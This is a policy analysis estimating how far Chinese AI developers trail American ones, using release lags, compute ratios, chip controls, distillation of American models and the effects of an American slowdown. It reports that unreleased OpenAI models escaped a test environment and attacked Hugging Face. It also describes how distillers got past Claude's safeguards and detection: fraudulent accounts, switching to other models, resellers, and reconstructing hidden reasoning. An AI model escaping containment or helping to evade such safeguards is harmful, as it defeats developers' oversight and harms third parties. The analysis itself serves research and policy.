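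### Testing the two months on 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview under restrictions in April 2026 and began selling Claude Fable 5 to the general public in June. If Fable 5 was about as capable as Mythos, the public waited two months for that level of capability, plus however long Anthropic had used Mythos internally before April. That delay fits the correction for one company. The wait may have been shorter for the United States as a whole, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which was nearly as capable, had been on sale since April.

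Later cases point to a longer wait before release. In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lag based on release dates could not have counted those models. In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns, and in November Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models. A cancelled model has no release date, so the comparison leaves it out. If a company stops releasing models but keeps building them, its hidden lead over its own public models grows by a month every month.

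The gap can also be checked in the other direction, by measuring how long China takes to match Mythos. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model of that level widely by the end of 2026, about eight months after Mythos launched. scaling01 projected March 2027. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* still described a Chinese equivalent as months away. If so, the lag behind this unusually strong model was already longer than the six or seven months that release dates usually show.

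One result suggests a much smaller gap. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* discussed the claim in September, only about three months after Anthropic documented Mythos 5. But nobody had independently verified the scores, and they come from one benchmark whose results Z.ai chose to publish.

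Two months is a reasonable central estimate for the middle of 2026, but it was probably too long in April and too short by the end of the year. An assessor working after November should check when each American company last released its best model instead of continuing to use two months.

### What rivals may be holding back

It is harder to establish how long the rival waits before announcing a finished model. In AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a former ByteDance researcher said that some Chinese laboratories copy from Claude "just to be fast". This supports the idea that they are in a hurry, but it doesn't show how long Moonshot or Alibaba holds a model back. In eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, a speaker from the Chinese industry said that American firms probably have better internal systems than they release, but he had no view inside those firms either.

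Chinese developers may also be changing how they release models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports signs that Alibaba is moving towards closed releases. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report from November that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Outsiders can't tell whether a model is late because of a chip shortage or because its developer is deliberately withholding it.

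A secret government model would never appear on a public index. It would still need many chips, and large data centres are easier to find than software. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies track where foreign competitors keep large amounts of computing power and how they use it. Until somebody has that information, an assessor should treat the rival's wait as a range. If the rival waits up to two months where the estimate assumed none, the whole correction disappears.

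### How much more computing power the leader has

Comparing computing power, or compute, gives a second estimate of the gap, one that depends much less on release dates. Developers need compute to train models, run the experiments that lead to better training methods, and serve customers. Published ratios of American to Chinese compute vary from 3.5:1 to 16:1, mostly because they compare different things.

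The highest figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP). As ChinaTalk reports it, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. 80,000 Hours gives the same 16 to 1 as a ratio between the two countries, but IFP's own report on automated AI research puts the national ratio at about 10 to 1, so the laboratory and national ratios are not interchangeable.

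Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, estimates about 9 to 1 between the countries but only 3.5 to 1 between one leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart. The two are connected by how each country divides its chips:

laboratory ratio = national ratio × (American laboratory's share of US compute ÷ Chinese laboratory's share of Chinese compute)

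A national compute lead of 9 to 1 shrinks to 3.5 to 1 between laboratories only if the Chinese laboratory holds about 2.6 times as large a share of its country's compute as the American one does. A national lead of 10 to 1 grows to 16 to 1 only if the American laboratories hold the larger share. The estimates therefore probably cover different laboratories, or one covers single laboratories and the other covers groups. The ratio depends heavily on which companies are compared. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, put Google at about 15% of the world's advanced AI compute, OpenAI at 5–10% and DeepSeek at barely 1%. On those figures, Google had about 15 times as much compute as DeepSeek, and OpenAI had five to ten times as much.

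Older national figures are lower. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the chips suitable for AI development and China had 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) shows shares of 77% and 12%, a ratio of 6.4 to 1, although the text has "roughly 10 times more compute".

Some figures cover only new chips. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, from an investment newsletter, relays Epoch AI's estimate that the United States received about 72% of the computing power added worldwide between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10%. China received 18% of the chips by number, so counting chips would make its share of computing power look almost twice as large as it is. The American share of new computing power rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026. Since recent chips make up most of the world's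 stock, older ratios of American to Chinese computing power probably understate the current one.

If a Chinese company rents chips in Thailand, a count of compute by country would include them in Thailand's total. Predicting when a rival could build a dangerous model requires knowing how much compute one developer can use, wherever the chips are. National totals are more useful for predicting how many copies of a model a country could run.

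### From a ratio to months

Better algorithms let a developer get the same result from less compute. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, so a company that triples its chips and makes its training five times as efficient has 15 times as much effective compute.

Suppose the leader has *R* times as much effective compute as the rival, and the rival's grows *g*-fold every year. After *t* years the rival has *g*^*t* times what it started with. It reaches the leader's present level when *g*^*t* = *R*, which gives:

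months = 12 × ln(*R*) / ln(*g*)

With a ratio of 16 and 15-fold growth a year, the gap is 12 × 2.77 / 2.71, or about 12 months. With 30-fold growth, it is about 10 months. IFP says that training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. If so, a developer would reach 30-fold growth by also tripling its physical compute each year.

| Comparison | Ratio | Months at 15-fold growth | Months at 30-fold growth |
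|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratories (IFP, in ChinaTalk) | 16 | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| Countries (IFP) | 10 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| Countries (Parrack) | 9 | 9.7 | 7.8 |
| Countries, 2025 (RAND) | 6.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Countries, 2024 (AI Futures Project) | 5 | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| Single laboratories (Parrack) | 3.5 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

The Institute for Progress estimates a gap of about 13 months from its ratio of 16, using a different method. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, describes the method as an analysis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and ChinaTalk says it is based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. For the same ratio, the formula gives 13 months if growth is about 13-fold a year, which is close to the slower of the two rates above.

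Errors in the ratio have a limited effect on the gap because the formula uses the ratio's logarithm. Doubling the ratio adds about three months to the gap at 15-fold growth and about two and a half at 30-fold. The difference between ratios of 16 and 3.5 is still large enough to change a decision.

The calculation assumes that both sides use their compute equally efficiently. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese developers have an overall advantage in efficiency, although people often credit them with one because scarce compute forces them to economise. Finding better algorithms takes compute for many experiments, and American companies probably have the best researchers. Epoch AI puts junior research pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Chinese developers have made important efficiency gains, but they often publish them, so American companies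 can use them too. If the leader were twice as efficient as the rival, a compute ratio of 16 would be equivalent to a ratio of 32.

The lag between individual models can differ greatly from what the formula predicts. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. A tenfold disadvantage should mean a lag of eight to ten months, but R1 appeared within months of o1 and came close to it on some benchmarks. Companies were then rushing to copy a new technique, training models to reason at length before answering, which improved results much more than most innovations do. The formula is better suited to estimating the average gap over a year or two than to predicting when the next surprising model will appear.

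To estimate when a rival will reach the leader's present level, an assessor needs the rival's growth rate in the formula. If chip shortages held that rate to tenfold a year, closing a 16-fold gap would take more than 14 months. Using the leader's growth rate instead shows how long ago the leader was at the rival's present level.

### Comparing the two estimates

The compute estimate concerns what developers can build, so it should be compared with the observed lag after correcting for unreleased models. The observed lag averaged six months in the first eight months of 2026, and the two-month correction raises it to eight months.

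With a compute ratio of 16, the formula predicts a lag of 10 to 12 months, so Chinese developers are doing two to four months better than their compute suggests. With a ratio of 10, they are doing about as well as expected or slightly better, and with a ratio of 3.5 they are doing worse. The usual explanation for a lag shorter than predicted is that Chinese developers learn from American models, but an assessor has to settle on a ratio before knowing whether the lag is shorter than predicted. ChinaTalk's account of the Institute for Progress's work compares a compute advantage of 13 months with a lag of six or seven, which leaves about half the advantage to explain. If American companies do hold models back for two months longer, the unexplained part falls to between four and five months.

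### Chip controls and the ways around them

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. It has leverage because the best chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. IFP estimates that the controls on chipmaking equipment have given the United States an advantage of 50 to 100 times in the *production* of AI compute. China has reduced this to about 10 to 1 in the compute it can use, by four routes:

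- the US government has approved the sale of some powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200;
- smugglers bring in chips that it has not approved;
- foundries such as TSMC and Samsung may make chips for companies in third countries that are secretly acting for Chinese buyers;
- Chinese developers legally rent chips in foreign data centres.

Smuggling gets the most publicity but has not always supplied the most computing power. RAND reports that a Chinese proxy company obtained about 3 million chip components from TSMC for Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips. Together, the components had the computing power of roughly a million Nvidia H100s, a leading chip of 2023. The highest estimates of smuggling at the time were typically in the tens of thousands of chips.

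Renting has become at least as important. The White House claimed that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's newest chips through cloud services in Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded, according to Heffernan. In the autumn the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on foreign data centres that lend capacity to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reports that data centres in the region then had spare capacity, which suggests the rules were having an effect. On 16 November Washington said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

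IFP thinks tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the national ratio to well over 100, adding "several months" to the American lead. The formula gives eight to ten extra months for a rise from 10 to 100. The gain would come slowly, though, because China would keep the chips it already has.

Chinese factories could push the ratio the other way. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese chips were catching up on several measures of performance but major bottlenecks remained. RAND estimated that to replace 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, a Chinese developer might need 300,000 of Huawei's best, along with more electricity and harder engineering. DeepSeek is nevertheless moving its software to Huawei's chips. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early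 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and perhaps not until the late 2030s if it becomes strict.

Money and electricity limit both sides. Heffernan cites a projection that large American technology companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, 7.5 times the $102 billion projected for their Chinese counterparts. Chinese start-ups lack capital as well as chips, as Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026, so lifting the export controls would not by itself be enough for them to catch up. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and IFP warns that slow grid connections and local opposition to data centres could limit American growth.

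China could also concentrate the compute it has. The AI Futures Project imagined a single national project with 10% of the world's compute, facing an American leader with 15–20%. The ratio would then be only 1.5 to 2, equivalent to between one and three months. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours still described the Chinese industry as divided between several technology giants and a handful of start-ups. Pooling may also achieve less than it once would have, because, as Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* says, America's technology giants each have more advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined. But Beijing could order a merger faster than it could build chip factories, so an assessor should include that possibility when estimating how soon a rival *might* catch up.

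### Forecasts of the gap

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. In spring 2025 RAND predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but it did not do so on Epoch AI's scores. A few months later CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that the gap should widen as chip controls took hold. The measured gap had not widened by September 2026, although the controls leaked so much that this was a weak test of the prediction.

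In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, but was less certain about later years. It quoted Tang Jie of Zhipu as saying that the gap may be widening. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which has an interest in selling chips to China, said in 2025 that China was "right behind us". Anthropic, which has an interest in restricting its rivals, says that closing the loopholes in export controls and stopping the large-scale copying of American models might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. With both measures, IFP's best case is a lead of more than two years.

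In November, Tom's Hardware suggested that the gap could reach nine months as Chinese developers lost access to rented chips and the outputs of American models. That would be a substantial change from the summer, but the forecast was made soon after the new restrictions. Two or three more Chinese releases should show whether it was right.

### Whether AI-assisted research will widen the gap

The strongest reason to expect a wider gap is that AI systems increasingly do AI research. A company with more compute can run more of these systems, and a company with better models gets more research from each. Epoch AI therefore thinks the capability gap could grow even if the compute ratio stays fixed.

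The formula shows that this argument requires the leader to gain more from AI research than the rival does. With a ratio of 16 and growth of 15-fold a year, the gap is 12 months. If AI doubles growth to 30-fold a year for both sides, the gap shrinks to 10 months, because the rival covers the same distance faster. If the leader alone grows 30-fold for a year, the ratio doubles to 32 and the gap widens to about 15 months at the rival's unchanged pace.

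There are reasons to expect that it would. AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, however many of them there were. The AI Futures Project modelled an extreme case in which AI multiplied the research workforce by 1,000, with each worker as good as the best human, and found that progress sped up only 25 times because compute was limited. A rival short of compute would reach that limit sooner. The leader could also use its best models for research before anyone else had access to them.

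Evidence that this has begun is mixed. Anthropic's own measurements suggest that a faster trend began with its Mythos models, but IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent scores showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP also notes that shortages of data or compute might keep progress at its present rate even after AI does all the research. Rivals can also use AI for research, including any American models they can access. A thief who copied the leader's best model could erase much of the lead at once, and IFP says AI companies cannot currently prevent a well-resourced state from stealing their models.

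## Working out how much rivals depend on the leader

The claim's second premise is that the leader's restraint would not slow the rival much. That depends partly on how much of the rival's progress comes from the leader. A rival that does all its own research can carry on if the leader stops, but one that relies on the leader's models and methods will run short of new ones to build on.

ChinaTalk calls this kind of help "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding close behind another rider, where there is less wind. Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already proven. They can also buy training data once the price has fallen, hire people who know how the leader works, or steal from it.

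An assessor needs to know how many months further behind the rival would be if it could not draw on the leader's work. A channel for drawing on that work adds to this number only if it helps the rival more than the leader. As Epoch AI points out, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold if both sides benefit equally from the same technique. Copying can at most bring the rival level with the leader, and to pull ahead the rival needs better ideas or more compute of its own.

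### What a student model gets from its teacher

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explained that Google makes its small, cheap Gemini Flash models this way from larger Gemini models. Helen Toner runs a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security and is a former OpenAI board member.

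Training a student model on a teacher's worked examples lets the student's developer shorten or skip some of the later stages of training, but it doesn't produce a copy of the teacher. The developer still has to supply a base model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text, and the chips to train it further.

The best public evidence on how much this helps comes from DeepSeek. It used its R1 model to generate about 800,000 worked examples, roughly 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and trained several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on them. Epoch AI gives the results on AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Active parameters are the parameters a model uses to process any one token.

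| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

MATH is too easy to show how much the students lost. The 14-billion-parameter student kept 97% of its teacher's score on MATH, 87% on AIME and 83% on GPQA. The smallest student kept 86% on MATH but less than half on GPQA, where guessing alone would score 25%.

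Epoch AI estimates that without distillation, the same GPQA scores would have required several times as much pre-training compute, and the same MATH scores hundreds of times as much or more. Because the estimates differ so much between tests, neither is a safe guide to general ability, and Epoch AI looked for broader cases. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one of the improvements, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on its contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts.

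Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold.

The leader gets less in return, because a strong model can learn little from a weaker one. Western companies behind the leader do benefit. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, gives the example of Inkling, a Western model whose developer learned from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi. That was lawful, whereas American companies forbid the equivalent use of GPT or Claude.

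### How much copying the companies have caught

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published evidence that Chinese developers were distilling their models on a large scale (Wildeford and Bearman, *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*). The most detailed account, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), attributed to three companies over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's second disclosure, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covered seven companies that September.

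| Developer | Exchanges in the February disclosure | Exchanges in the September disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
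| SenseTime | – | No count given |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February total. Some of that growth may reflect better detection. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* says Anthropic reported Alibaba's campaign to two senators in June, counting 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is 640,000 a day. The later count works out to 1.6 million a day from May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million.

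The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student model learned. Nathan Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most distillation is fairly mundane, with developers using a great many tokens to clean and refine data they already have and ending up with a few good training examples. Zhipu's campaign fits that description, since it used most of its roughly 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to clean reasoning it had already extracted from Claude.

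Anthropic says that Alibaba not only distilled Claude but also used it to build internal software for developing models, create training tasks and work on model design. In these cases the rival relies on the leader's model to help with its own research. CNAS (2026) sees this as a growing concern because AI systems are starting to speed up their own development. A copied model could then help its new owner do research as well as answer customers.

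Rivals can also start distilling a new model quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Customers benefit only after the rival has trained and released its own next model, which takes longer.

Rivals can also switch which model they extract skills from. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up because of that model's safeguards and turned to another American company's leading model, using an older Claude model to grade the answers. So one company cannot stop this extraction by withholding its best model as long as a competitor sells one nearly as good. Chinese developers depend much more on American models as a group than on any one company's models.

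### From exchanges to months

Chinese companies distil American models. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, issued a joint warning that named six Chinese developers. According to MeriTalk, the agencies estimated that these companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The Jamestown Foundation also found papers from 2024 to 2026 in which Chinese researchers openly describe how to distil the step-by-step reasoning of leading models. Some of the papers also describe how to avoid detection.

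The authorities disagree about how much distillation contributes. The agencies call it the "critical core" of these companies' strategy for developing models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Toner told the Senate in April, before the largest campaigns came to light, that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main factor in how quickly Chinese developers follow. The agencies' phrase does not settle the point, because a company can put distillation at the centre of its strategy and gain only a few months from it.

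The American companies benefit if people believe that their Chinese rivals depend heavily on them. In its letter to the senators, Anthropic asked Congress to help American developers share information about attacks, to close loopholes in the chip controls, and to penalise the Chinese companies. In February it argued that Chinese progress makes the chip controls look as if they are failing, when much of that progress comes from copying. This argument helps a company that wants tighter controls. Anthropic says that, in its own experiments, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected, but it gives no scores.

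Its critics also have interests. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng calling the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic named three months later. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) likewise stresses that the technique is normal in the industry. That is true and relevant to whether the practice is wrong, but it doesn't help establish how many months Chinese developers gain from it.

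### Rebuilding a method from its outline

A follower can also save time by learning what works. Research is expensive largely because most ideas fail, and a competitor's success shows which idea is worth pursuing. The follower may need only a blog post, a rumour or a good guess to identify it.

Epoch AI describes a well-documented case from biology. In late 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 became far better than any earlier program at predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind had outlined the design without giving details of the architecture or training. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI roughly estimates that it took half as much compute. The outline was therefore enough for the academics to get close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, but not to match it.

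The technique of reasoning at length used in OpenAI's o1 similarly spread to DeepSeek and several other developers within months. Epoch AI has heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced it about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. That is weak evidence, but it is plausible that methods spread fastest between companies whose staff live in the same city and know one another. The leader's discoveries may therefore keep it ahead of other American developers only very briefly.

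Copying a method still takes work. A rival that understood everything about the leader's model on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model of its own, and the leader would make further progress in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute on experiments than on the final training of their models, which suggests that Chinese companies can't simply copy finished methods.

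The leader also learns from its rivals through this channel, more than through any of the others. DeepSeek, for example, published a way to cut the memory a model needs while running (multi-head latent attention, or MLA) and a way to train models by trial and error that uses less compute (group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO). Epoch AI doubts that the exchange of methods favours the follower nearly enough to offset a tenfold shortage of compute. Nobody has a good estimate of how many months the follower gains on balance.

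### Late purchases, new staff and theft

Developers buy much of their training material from specialist suppliers. This includes text written by experts and training environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, such as a broken program with tests that check whether the model has repaired it. According to ChinaTalk, the leading companies pay a premium for the newest environments, and the suppliers sell them more widely and far more cheaply some months later. In ChinaTalk's illustration, which is not based on a recorded price, a developer that waits pays a tenth as much for the same training and can spend the difference on something else. The leader's only benefit from paying more is having the material first.

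Hiring probably helps the leader more than its rivals. Toner notes that a method that took months of experiments to find may fit into a single sentence. Researchers take such knowledge with them when they change jobs, so a new employer has it from their first day. But researchers move in both directions, the American companies pay more, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A Chinese developer gains from each researcher who returns, but it loses more people than it gets back.

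Theft can involve secrets, data or whole models. Toner lists three recent cases:

- In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal message channels and took information about how the company develops its models.
- In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking confidential files in 2022 and 2023, many of them about Google's AI chips.
- In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

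None of the three cases involved a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Weights are the most valuable thing to steal, because a thief with chips to run them could use everything the model can do without the research team, the months of work or the cost of training. The file for a leading model today is probably several terabytes, so smuggling it out would be difficult but possible.

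Unlike distillation, theft doesn't require a model to be on sale, so a leader who withholds a model from the public is still exposed to it. Theft also gives the rival the whole gain at once. In past years thieves apparently got secrets and data but no frontier model, so an average over those years can't be used to estimate how much a rival would gain from stealing one. An assessor should treat the theft of a frontier model as a separate scenario instead of adding a month or two to the estimate for drafting.

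### The estimate of 6.5 months

Several people have estimated the effect of distillation in months. ChinaTalk considers IFP's estimate the best so far and says that others have reached broadly similar figures, though with a fairly wide spread. IFP starts from the 13-month lead that it thinks American companies should have from their compute and estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with R1 and Qwen, that distillation erases about 6.5 months of it, or half. ChinaTalk adds this to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI measured and concludes that Chinese developers would trail by 13 to 14 months without distillation.

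The agreement between the 13 to 14 months and IFP's original 13 may mean very little. If IFP chose the 6.5 months to account for the difference between 13 months and the observed lag, adding it back to the lag is bound to give about 13 again. The agreement is informative only to the extent that the 6.5 months came from the distillation experiments alone.

Converting the months back into compute allows a rough check. IFP's 13 months correspond to a 16-fold advantage in compute, so on a logarithmic scale half of those months correspond to the square root of 16. IFP's estimate therefore amounts to saying that distillation makes a Chinese developer's compute go four times as far. In general:

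months gained = 13 × ln(saving) / ln(16)

A twofold saving corresponds to about three months, a threefold saving to five, and Olmo 3's sixfold saving to more than eight. A fourfold saving is within Epoch AI's "several times" and below its upper bound, so 6.5 months is plausible, but the same evidence would support anything from three months to eight.

The experiments with R1 also differ from what Chinese companies do with Claude. DeepSeek was teaching small models and had full access to its own teacher's reasoning, whereas Alibaba wants a large model that is good at nearly everything and has to work from a teacher that hides much of its reasoning. Both differences probably make the R1 results overstate the benefit. On the other hand, DeepSeek used only 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax collected 100 billion from Claude, based on Lambert's guess that each exchange contained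 10,000 tokens, and Alibaba's campaign was more than ten times as large as MiniMax's.

A second check estimates how much drafting could explain by subtracting the observed lag from the lag that compute alone would predict on IFP's scale. The following table shows the results with and without the two-month correction for unreleased models.

| Compute ratio | Lag expected from compute | Left to explain if the real lag is 6 months | Left to explain if it is 8 months |
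|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 10 | 11 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 3.5 | 6 months | 0 | −2 months |

A ratio of 3.5 leaves nothing for drafting to explain. IFP's figure is consistent only with the highest ratio and the shorter lag. Even then, attributing 6.5 months to distillation leaves almost nothing to attribute to copied methods, cheap data and theft, although ChinaTalk expects these to push the total above 6.5 months.

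Both can be right if Chinese developers are otherwise less efficient than American ones, which is quite possible given their smaller budgets for experiments and staff. If American companies got twice as much from each chip, every figure in the last two columns would rise by more than three months.

Three to seven months is a fair working range for all drafting by Chinese developers up to the summer of 2026. IFP's figure of 6.5 months is near the top of that range. An assessor who uses it as a central estimate is assuming a compute ratio close to 16, and should state that assumption.

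### Whether rivals could manage without the leader

A rival that lost the leader's help could find substitutes, so even an accurate figure for its past reliance would not show how much it would lose. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 to reason purely by trial and error, with no examples from another model. This worked, though the process was less efficient and the results less polished. American companies pay experts in medicine, law and mathematics to write worked solutions, and China has plenty of such experts too. Chinese developers can also learn from one another's open-weight models. Distilling Claude is cheaper and faster than any of these, so losing access would raise their costs and delay them but not stop them.

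The largest gains in reasoning come from a stage of training in which the teacher model plays only a small part. Epoch AI, citing Lambert, explains that a model develops broad reasoning skills by attempting many tasks and learning from its own successes and failures. Examples from a stronger model give it a better start, but the developer still has to build the training environments and pay for the compute. Lambert calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged" because they are very large for a skill the developer doesn't yet have a good way to train, and much smaller elsewhere.

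Toner warns against basing policy on the assumption that Chinese advances rest solely on theft, since Chinese scientists are innovative. Just Security, however, stresses that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". The two statements are compatible with each other and with a range of three to seven months.

ChinaTalk observes that Chinese developers have distilled coding and multi-step computer work most heavily, and are also closest to the Americans in these skills. MiniMax's campaign, which made up about four-fifths of the exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure, concentrated on them, and so did Alibaba's. This pattern is what one would expect if distillation mattered a great deal. But it would also fit if distillation mattered less, because a computer can check automatically whether a program works, which makes coding one of the easiest skills to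 train by trial and error without a teacher model.

A rival may be able to gain dangerous capabilities by distilling a leader's model without ever asking it about them. Anthropic reports that, in its experiments, distilling a frontier model's general reasoning made the student model better at biology and cyberattacks, even when the examples contained little about either. If so, a leader could not prevent this by blocking only the dangerous questions.

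### The defences of late 2026

By the end of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation harder. Both hide their models' full reasoning, run automated filters that look for attempts to extract it, and check any reasoning that a user sends back. Anthropic also requires some suspicious customers to prove their identity. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests a 90–99% fall in the data that distillers collect, and OpenAI says testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

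A 90% fall in data would reduce the benefit by less than 90%. If MiniMax did collect 100 billion tokens, a tenth of that would still be more than twice what DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen models. A 99% cut would leave 1 billion, a quarter of DeepSeek's amount. The low end of Anthropic's range would therefore be an inconvenience and the high end a serious shortage, at least for a developer of MiniMax's size.

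Rivals can also get around the defences, as Anthropic expects. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on these reconstructions improved dramatically. In coding, much of what a student model needs isn't hidden, because a customer who uses Claude to write software has to see the code and Claude's actions, and can test whether the code works.

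The defences against distillation create a natural experiment. If distillation saves Chinese developers six months, their models that began training after the autumn of 2026 should fall noticeably further behind, but if it saves them two, the change may be too small to see. The United States tightened its restrictions on rented chips in the same months, so a wider gap could have either cause. Comparing the models' progress in different skills would help to separate the two. A shortage of chips should slow progress in every field, whereas the defences should slow it most in subjects such as mathematics, where the valuable part of an answer is the reasoning, and least in coding.

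## Estimating what rivals would do if the leader slowed down

Chinese developers would probably be three to seven months further behind without American developers' work, so an American slowdown would leave them less to build on. Opponents of slowing down often assume that China would carry on at full speed. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues for pacing, which means running frontier AI research below its maximum speed while still using existing systems. But Amodei also warns, as quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). On that reasoning, a six-month slowdown uses up six months of the lead.

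ChinaTalk disagrees, concluding that the United States could slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people think, perhaps without an agreement with China. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the main reason is that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. mtslive's *America First* makes the same argument but admits that it is speculation.

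The effect on rivals depends on who slows down and how. Rivals lose very little if a single company slows, but Chinese developers lose more if all American companies cap their research or hold back their releases. To estimate these losses, an assessor first needs to know how much research slows when a developer has less compute.

### How research speed depends on compute

A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments at once and put more AI systems to work as researchers. But research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments can't begin until others have finished.

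A simple formula captures this:

ratio of research speeds = (ratio of compute)^α

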